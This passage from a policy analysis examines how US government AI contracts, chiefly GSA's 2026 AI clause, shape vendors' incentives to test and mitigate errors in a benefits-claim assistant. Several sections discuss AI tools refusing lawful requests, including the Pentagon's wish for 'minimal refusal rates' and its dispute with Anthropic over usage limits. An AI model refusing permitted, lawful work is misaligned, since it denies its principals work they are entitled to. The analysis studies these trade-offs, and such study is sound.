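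Paying for usage gives the agency something to withhold, but perhaps not enough. An agency that spends $300,000 a year will pay $900,000 over three years, while the acceptance test in the previous section required a holdback of at least $2 million. The vendor also earns more when its model reads and writes more text, whether or not the answers are right. But an agency with no minimum purchase can stop buying next month instead of waiting for renewal, unless lock-in prevents it.

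### How much vendors need the government

Anthropic gets less than 1% of its annual revenue from government contracts, according to the prospectus for its planned stock market listing, as summarised in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Warns US Government Actions Could Hurt Customer Ties Ahead Of IPO*. OpenAI's direct federal income also looked small in early 2026. Poulson's *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed amid degradation of transparency* reports that the company's largest publicly recorded payout was $3.5m, from the military's Cyber Command. The Pentagon had committed only $2m under another contract, widely reported as worth $200m. These figures may not include sales through resellers and cloud companies.

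SpaceX, which owns the maker of the Grok models, gets about a fifth of its revenue from federal agencies, according to Hindustan Times' *The Secrets Revealed in SpaceX’s IPO Filing*. Its customers include NASA and the agency that runs US spy satellites, so most of that money is probably not for AI. Despite this revenue, SpaceX warned investors that it might prioritise its own plans for data centres in space over new government work, according to Semafor's *SpaceX IPO filing lays out Musk’s interplanetary manifesto*.

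The developers of the largest models could lose all their current federal sales without much damage. A specialist firm that sells only benefits software has almost no other customers, so losing those sales could close it down. Agencies therefore have more leverage over the firm that builds an assistant than over the company that trained the model inside it.

The developers have more at stake than their current revenue, though. A company that sells a year of its best product for $1 is presumably trying to win later business. OpenAI says that more than a million government employees already use ChatGPT and that its new deal makes the product available to about 23 million. Anthropic told a court in March 2026 that it had expected its public-sector business to grow to several billion dollars within five years. GSA could use this prospect of future business by making a place in the next round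 of deals depend on test results.

Reputation can matter more than either. Anthropic made its March filings after the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk in a dispute over limits on how the military could use its models. Business Standard's *Anthropic says Pentagon blacklisting could hit sales, harm reputation* (2026) reports that the company expected to lose more than $150m a year from existing and expected defence contracts, and estimated that it could lose several billion dollars across its whole business in 2026. More than 100 business customers had contacted it with concerns, and one financial technology firm had cut a $10m contract to $5m. Anthropic was suing the government and had an incentive to stress the damage, but even a fraction of it would far exceed any holdback.

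In the benefits example, suppose a published test failure costs the vendor $10m in profit from other customers, on top of the $4m in future contracts. The necessary detection probability then falls from 25% to about 7%. The added loss encourages mitigation only if it falls mainly on vendors that skipped it, because a vendor that faces the same risk of bad publicity either way has no extra reason to mitigate.

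Buyers can also use their leverage to make vendors less cautious. Biddle (2026) reports in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that the Pentagon wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates". Armed forces may have good reasons to avoid a tool that refuses lawful requests. But a vendor that wants the next contract will try to supply whatever the buyer rewards, and rewarding fewer refusals could also lead to weaker safeguards.

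### Resellers and scarce suppliers

Agencies can buy the discounted OpenAI and Anthropic models directly, through resellers or through cloud marketplaces. A reseller that holds the contract can't retrain the model, change its safeguards or see most of its test results. If an agency gives the reseller a bad rating, the reseller can do little more than complain to the developer, which can keep selling through another reseller with a clean record.

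The agency should therefore keep a separate record for each part of the system. The developer's record would cover the model and list the version the agency tested, and the assistant vendor's record would cover the reviewers and the interface. A reseller should answer only for things it controls, such as telling the agency before the model changes. The contract also has to let the agency share its results with other buyers, or those who buy the model through a different reseller won't see the developer's record.

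A threat to exclude a supplier is hard to believe when there are few alternatives. In October 2026, the Department of Health and Human Services announced that it intended to award a contract for Claude without competition, according to The Vanguard USA's *GSA and Anthropic set 40% Claude discount under OneGov* (2026). An agency that thinks only one product meets its needs can't credibly threaten to drop it.

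Research on banning corrupt suppliers finds a similar problem. *An Economic Analysis of Debarment* (Auriol and Søreide, 2017) concludes that bans make little difference where competition is strong. Where competition is weak, a ban can deter corruption if firms value future contracts and run some risk of detection. But an earlier version of the paper adds that each ban leaves fewer suppliers, which makes it easier for the rest to collude on price.

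The agency's own costs also affect whether it will drop a careless vendor. Suppose that doing so would raise the price of the next contract by $1.5m, because only two bidders would remain. Switching to a careful vendor would prevent $3m of expected harm, so the public would gain. But if the agency counts only a tenth of that harm, it sees a benefit of $0.3m and keeps the careless vendor. The vendor can predict this, so the threat of losing future business is not credible in this case.

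A threat to handicap a vendor in later bids is more credible than a threat to ban it. Under a formula like Acea's, a vendor with a poor record can still win if its rivals are much more expensive, so the agency never has to go without a supplier. But a handicap is a weaker deterrent. If a poor record halves the vendor's chance of winning each later contract, the vendor loses $2m instead of $4m, and the agency has to catch half of the vendors that skip the work, instead of a quarter, for the threat to be effective.

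## What government contract terms for AI reward today

Holdbacks, bonds and scored tenders change a vendor's behaviour only if governments put them into contracts. The US General Services Administration (GSA) spent 2026 writing standard terms for the AI it buys. Nearly all of these terms set minimums, and a vendor that exceeds them gains almost nothing.

### One clause, three versions

GSA released the first draft of its AI clause on 6 March 2026. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026), a law firm's alert, calls it the most comprehensive attempt so far to define what federal contractors owe the government when they supply AI. Industry objected strongly, partly because the draft banned every AI component made or controlled outside the United States. GSA published a milder version on 17 June and issued the final clause, GSAR 552.239-7001, on 28 September.

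The clause has applied to new GSA solicitations since 19 October, according to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. Contracting officers, the officials who sign contracts for the government, may also add it to existing contracts. GSA issued it as a "class deviation", which serves as policy until GSA withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking, so the wording could still change.

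The clause covers purchases in which a large language model is a material feature and government data goes into the model or comes out of it. It would cover the benefits assistant. Most of the terms protect that data. Vendors must keep it apart from other customers' data, delete it when the contract ends and not train models on it without permission. These terms help claimants but don't prevent wrongful refusals. Fewer terms deal with how the system behaves.

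| Term in the final clause | Type | What a vendor gains by doing more |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable efforts towards accuracy and objectivity | Floor | Nothing |
| Means for human oversight | Floor | Nothing |
| Checks on subcontractors, shown by attestations | Floor | Nothing |
| Notice of changes to the model | Floor | Nothing |
| Government's own assessments | Audit right | A lower risk of suspension, if the tests measure the improvement |
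| Suspension at any time | Penalty | A lower risk of lost income, if suspensions follow bad results |
| Decommissioning costs, up to 25% of the order | Penalty | A lower risk of paying them |

None of these terms is a reward. An agency that wants to reward safety has to design its own bonus or its own way to score safety when it compares bids.

### Floors that Vendor A would pass

The accuracy duty changed with each version. The March version required vendors to make "commercial efforts" to ensure that their systems were truthful and ideologically neutral. The June version dropped that qualifier and required vendors to ensure it, as Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026) points out. The final clause requires only "reasonable efforts" to prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity.

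The June wording was stricter, but no vendor can guarantee that a language model is always truthful, so honest firms would have hesitated to sign while careless ones signed anyway. *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) takes its title from how Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, greeted the change. She called the old requirement unworkable both technically and contractually.

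The new duty's weakness is that it covers effort, not results. Suppose one vendor's assistant wrongly refuses 1 eligible claimant in 1,000 and another's refuses 1 in 50. Both vendors can show a training plan, some test reports and a policy on accuracy, so both probably comply. If the agency thinks the second vendor's efforts were unreasonable, it would have to prove that.

The human oversight term has the same problem. The system must give the government "commercially reasonable means" to oversee it, intervene and trace what it did. Vendor A's product passes because its reviewers can overrule any recommendation, even though they have only ninety seconds for each claim.

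The clause does help an agency that wants to check the assistant's work itself. If an assistant works in several steps, such as searching a claimant's file and then reasoning about it, the vendor must make a summary of the recorded steps available in an audit trail. The agency could use that trail to see whether the assistant opened a claimant's payslips before recommending a refusal.

The main vendor has to make its best efforts to check the subcontractors behind its product. It can show this with their attestations and existing audit or certification documents, according to The Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026). A signed attestation takes little effort to get, and a vendor that tests its supplier's model receives no more credit than one that files the attestation.

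The duties also apply only to subcontractors that handle government data. Nvidia had argued over the summer that obligations should depend on who handles the data, not who built the model. That is sensible for data security, but it excludes a model developer that never sees a claim, even though the developer affects how often the assistant misreads a payslip. A vendor that runs a downloaded model on its own servers might have no covered supplier.

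### Notices that reward not looking

A vendor must give 30 days' written notice before it replaces a model. This is one of the more useful terms, since 30 days is long enough to run 300 fresh claims through the new version and compare the results. But the vendor often doesn't control the timing. When the model's developer retires a version, the vendor has five business days to tell the agency and must make its best efforts to provide access to the successor.

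Vendors must separately report any change that weakens safeguards, increases bias or degrades performance within seven days. In the June draft, the seven days began when the vendor identified the change, so a vendor that retested after every update would have had more to report than one that never checked. The final clause gives vendors a similar reason not to look for violations of its terms, because they must report a violation within 72 hours of gaining "actual knowledge" of it.

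A vendor may be tempted to avoid bad news by not measuring. An agency can remove that temptation by requiring the test, for example by making the vendor report results for 300 claims every month.

The incident-reporting duty is narrower still. According to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026), the final clause covers incidents that may affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of government data. A vendor must notify the government within 72 hours and send daily updates if one claimant's file leaks, but it probably has no duty to file an incident report if its assistant wrongly refuses 5,000 people.

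### A right to test

The government may run automated assessments of the model for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content" and anything else it chooses, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. Of all the terms, this one could do the most to support real mitigation.

GSA's March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would let the government test a system at any time, as configured for government users and with the government's own questions. Vendors would have to supply the interface for the tests, but GSA wouldn't have to show them the questions. The draft also classed the questions as government data, which vendors may not use for training, so a vendor that trained on them would breach its contract.

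Software companies disliked the secrecy. BSA, their trade association, asked GSA to use widely available evaluation methods instead of its own undisclosed ones. BSA has a point, because a vendor can't easily contest the result of a test it has never seen. But vendors can train for a public test, as in the holdback example. The June draft offered a reasonable compromise in which the government would reveal its methods only if it cited biased AI as the reason for acting against a vendor.

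The list of things to test is a bigger problem. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will that "ideological content" could mean very different things to different people. A vendor that doesn't know which test result might get it suspended will assign its staff to the one it fears most. It might work on the political tone of the assistant's answers and leave its mistakes on scanned payslips unfixed. This is the multitask problem again, and an agency can reduce it by stating in its own order which measure matters most.

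GSA also has no duty to test anything, and the published terms set no minimum frequency for these assessments. A vendor deciding whether to spend $1m on mitigation will ask how often the government runs them.

### What a failure costs the vendor

If the government ends an order for cause, the vendor has to pay the cost of removing the system, up to 25% of the order's value. The June draft had left the cap to the contracting officer, according to PilieroMazza (2026), a law firm's summary. On the $10m benefits contract, the most the vendor can owe is $2.5m. Skipping the mitigation therefore has to raise the chance of such a termination by:

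$1m ÷ $2.5m = 40 percentage points

If the vendor would also lose $1m of profit on the rest of the contract, the figure falls to about 29 points. That is still a lot because the agency has to find the failure, prove it and be willing to do without the assistant. The cap also applies to the cost of removing the system, which may be much less than $2.5m, not to the harm to claimants.

The cap is lower for smaller orders. An agency that spends $300,000 on usage could recover at most $75,000, and one that pays Google's price of $0.47 could recover at most 12 cents.

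Giving vendors a chance to correct failures weakens the penalty further. The June draft required written notice and time to fix the problem before a termination for cause, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). If the final terms work the same way, a vendor can skip the mitigation and wait without ever being worse off. It keeps $1m if nobody notices, and if the agency does notice, the vendor can start the work then, having saved the cost of the earlier months.

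The agency should let vendors correct failures, because that is fair to honest ones, but it should still deduct payment for the time before the correction. The mitigation costs about $28,000 a month over three years. If the agency would discover a missing month half the time, it needs to deduct about $56,000 for each one it discovers to offset what the vendor saves by skipping the mitigation.

Suspension may be the strongest penalty in the clause, and the agency can impose it without first convincing a court. The June draft let the government suspend a model until the vendor had fixed its performance, and the final clause lets it do so at any time. If the agency pays for the benefits assistant by usage, at an average of $278,000 a month, a four-month suspension costs the vendor about $1.1m in revenue.

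The same freedom makes suspension less useful as an incentive, because being careful protects a vendor less if officials can suspend it for unrelated reasons. An agency that can't process claims without the assistant also won't want to suspend it. GSA has tried to reduce that dependence by requiring vendors to let agencies export their data in standard formats and barring terms that make moving to a rival much harder.

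### Other governments' rules

The Office of Management and Budget issued two memos in April 2025 that apply across federal agencies. One, on using AI, requires agencies to test "high-impact" systems before use, assess their effects, monitor them and provide human oversight and appeals. A system that decides benefit claims would normally count as high-impact. These duties bind the agency, so they affect a vendor only if the agency puts them into the contract. The other memo, on buying AI, encourages agencies to write contracts around measured performance. This is the closest federal policy comes to a reward, but each agency decides what to measure and how much to pay.

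A third memo, from December 2025, carries out President Trump's order that agencies buy only language models that follow "unbiased AI principles". GSA removed most of that phrase from its clause, but the order remains in effect, and vendors must still hand over related documents and testing methods on request. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Will that an official could still use the accuracy requirement to put political pressure on a vendor, though the final version leaves less room for it.

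In March 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state officials to develop certifications in which AI vendors would explain their safeguards against harms such as illegal content and unlawful discrimination. These certifications address public harm more directly than most of GSA's terms do. But they set a minimum requirement that vendors meet with documents, so unless someone tests the claims, vendors could give the same kind of vague answers they gave on the FactSheets.

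The EU's AI Act classifies AI systems as high-risk if they help public authorities decide who gets essential benefits. Providers of these systems must manage risks, keep logs, design for human oversight and reach an appropriate level of accuracy. Fines for breaches can reach €15m or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so spending $1m on mitigation would be worthwhile even if the chance of detection were fairly low. The duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them by up to 16 months for these systems.

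A public buyer that doesn't want to depend on that timetable can put similar duties into its contract now. The Commission hosts voluntary model clauses for buying AI, updated in March 2025, with a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. They cover risk management, documentation, human oversight and audits, but leave out payment, acceptance and liability, the terms that could make mitigation profitable. A buyer has to write those itself.

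The UK's guidance on buying AI is also advisory, but its general procurement law provides for published supplier ratings, which GSA's clause lacks. Under the Procurement Act 2023, which took effect in February 2025, buyers normally have to set at least three performance indicators for contracts above £5m and publish a rating of the supplier at least once a year. Poor performance can also be a ground for excluding a supplier from later tenders.

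The benefits contract would be large enough to qualify. A published rating on wrongful refusals would give the vendor a reason to keep improving, because other buyers could see it. If the agency instead picks uptime, response time and punctual reports as its indicators, Vendor A can earn the top rating on all three without reducing wrongful refusals.

### What the law lets a buyer score

Agencies that want to reward bidders for exceeding minimum requirements face legal limits on award criteria. In the EU, the 2014 procurement directive requires each criterion to be linked to the subject matter of the contract. A benefits agency can score the wrongful refusal rate of the assistant it is buying, or the share of errors that the reviewers working on it will catch. It can't give points for a bidder's general corporate responsibility policy, and it would probably struggle to justify points for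 how much a developer spends on safety research across all its products.

This rule stops officials from favouring firms for reasons unrelated to the purchase, and it keeps scores close to what the public receives. But the rule also makes it hard for a buyer to reward company-wide practices, such as those that outside auditors of AI developers examine, unless the buyer can show how those practices affect the product.

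The directive also requires criteria to come with specifications that let the buyer verify bidders' claims, and the buyer must check those claims when in doubt. A promise of "responsible AI" that nobody can test is therefore a doubtful criterion, legally as well as economically. The directive lets buyers fix the price and have bidders compete on quality alone. The benefits agency could announce a price of $10m and choose the vendor whose assistant does best on fresh benefit claims. A vendor that skipped the mitigation could not then use its lower costs to underbid the others.

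UK law requires award criteria to relate to the contract's subject matter and to be clear, measurable and proportionate. US agencies have more discretion, but they must announce their criteria and then follow them.

*GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026) adds two limits. First, GSA can't use its regulation to demand a certification from bidders or contractors unless federal law allows it. An agency that wants monthly figures on planted errors would therefore probably do better to make them a deliverable in its own contract than to wait for a rule covering everyone. Second, a bad record can count against a vendor, but contracting officers should avoid repeatedly rejecting a firm as unfit because of the same past performance. Doing so could amount to an unofficial ban, which creates a legal risk.

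### When the buyer wants fewer safeguards

Some government buyers want less mitigation. GSA's March draft gave the government a licence to use a vendor's system for any lawful purpose and barred the system from refusing requests because of the vendor's "discretionary policies". Vendors did not have to retrain their models to comply, so a vendor that used a separate filter as its safeguard would apparently have had to switch it off for government users, while one that had trained the same caution into its model could have kept it.

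In the same draft, GSA also asked vendors to report any change that weakened their safety guardrails. The two terms are compatible if the government wants both to know about safeguards and to decide which ones apply to it. In June, GSA dropped the refusal ban and replaced the broad licence with one limited to the purposes and scope of work in each contract.

The March draft followed the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded by labelling the company a supply-chain risk. The federal appeals court in Washington later backed the company's removal from the department's supply chain, reading a supply-chain security law broadly, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor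 Speech*. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, The Vanguard USA reports.

The government has a serious argument. Legislatures and courts decide what the armed forces may do, and voters can remove the people who give the orders. An AI company's managers are unelected and can change its usage policy at short notice. A commander also can't rely on a tool that may refuse a lawful order during an operation.

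Critics answer that the law on AI surveillance and weapons is incomplete, so a use can be lawful because nobody has yet considered it. The vendor also knows more than the buyer about where its model fails, and may limit its use in autonomous weapons for that reason. The Pentagon could have bought from another vendor instead. Law360 expects the ruling to make contractors more careful about publicising disputes with the department, which would make those disputes harder for the public to judge.

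The Pentagon was entitled to choose a supplier with fewer limits. The label is harder to defend as a response to a disagreement over terms, because it also penalises the company in business unrelated to the disputed uses. It also affects other vendors' incentives. If a rival sees a 5% chance of losing $150m a year, the amount Anthropic expected to lose, then keeping a limit that officials dislike has an expected cost of $7.5m a year. By comparison, GSA's clause offers no reward for keeping a good safeguard, and its penalty for a failure is at most $2.5m on a $10m order. The government isn't united on this, though, since GSA agreed a new discount with Anthropic in October while the dispute was still in court.

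A civilian agency can have a similar conflict of interest. Suppose the benefits assistant wrongly refuses 1,000 people who should each have received $5,000. The agency saves $5m unless they appeal successfully. An agency short of money may not want a better assistant, and may be slow to notice that it has a bad one. No scoring rule helps if the agency picks the weights and prefers the wrongful refusals. Pressure to reduce them has to come from outside the agency, for example from a legislature that sets a maximum error rate or an auditor who reports to the legislature.

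Treating two kinds of mitigation differently also helps. Agencies can score better accuracy and human review because these make the product do the agreed job. Usage limits restrict which jobs the buyer may give it. Bidders should state those limits before the award, and the buyer should state its intended uses, so that either can decline the contract. GSA's June licence comes close to this because it is tied to the scope of work.

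### Purchases that the terms never reach

Much of this applies only to purchases made through a negotiated contract, so it does not cover the tools bought with purchasing cards or the unannounced AI features that Johnson and colleagues found in US cities. Similarly, GSA's clause does not apply if the AI is incidental to the product, so it may not cover a chatbot that a vendor adds to existing case-management software.

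It also doesn't normally apply to tools that a contractor uses internally, even if they incidentally process government data. Suppose the benefits agency hires a firm to review claims instead of buying an assistant, and the firm's staff run the same software on their own computers. Claimants face the same risk of a wrongful refusal, but the agency probably gets no right to test or suspend the software unless the contracting officer adds one.

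Central deals could close some of these gaps. State, local and tribal governments can also buy Claude at the federal discount, according to ExecutiveGov's *GSA, Anthropic Expand OneGov Claude Agreement* (2026). A city with no AI specialist could benefit if such a deal also gave it GSA's testing rights and test results. But vendors compete for these deals mainly on price and access, and an agency that buys through one may never compare vendors on safety.

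Someone then has to do the testing and understand the results, and the earlier cases of the Department of Veterans Affairs and New York City's hiring law suggest that many agencies lack people who can. GSA is also short of time for questions. In the memo that introduced its new rules, it tells staff to first upload the text to the agency's own chatbot and ask their questions there.

A shared team of ten testers, at $200,000 a year each, would cost $2m a year. That is about 0.1% of the $1.6bn that GSA says its agreements on advanced AI have saved, or 1% if the true saving is a tenth as large. The team could test each widely used product on realistic government tasks and send the results to every agency that buys it. Without such a team, few agencies will be able to use their right to test, and vendors will learn that signing the clause is enough.
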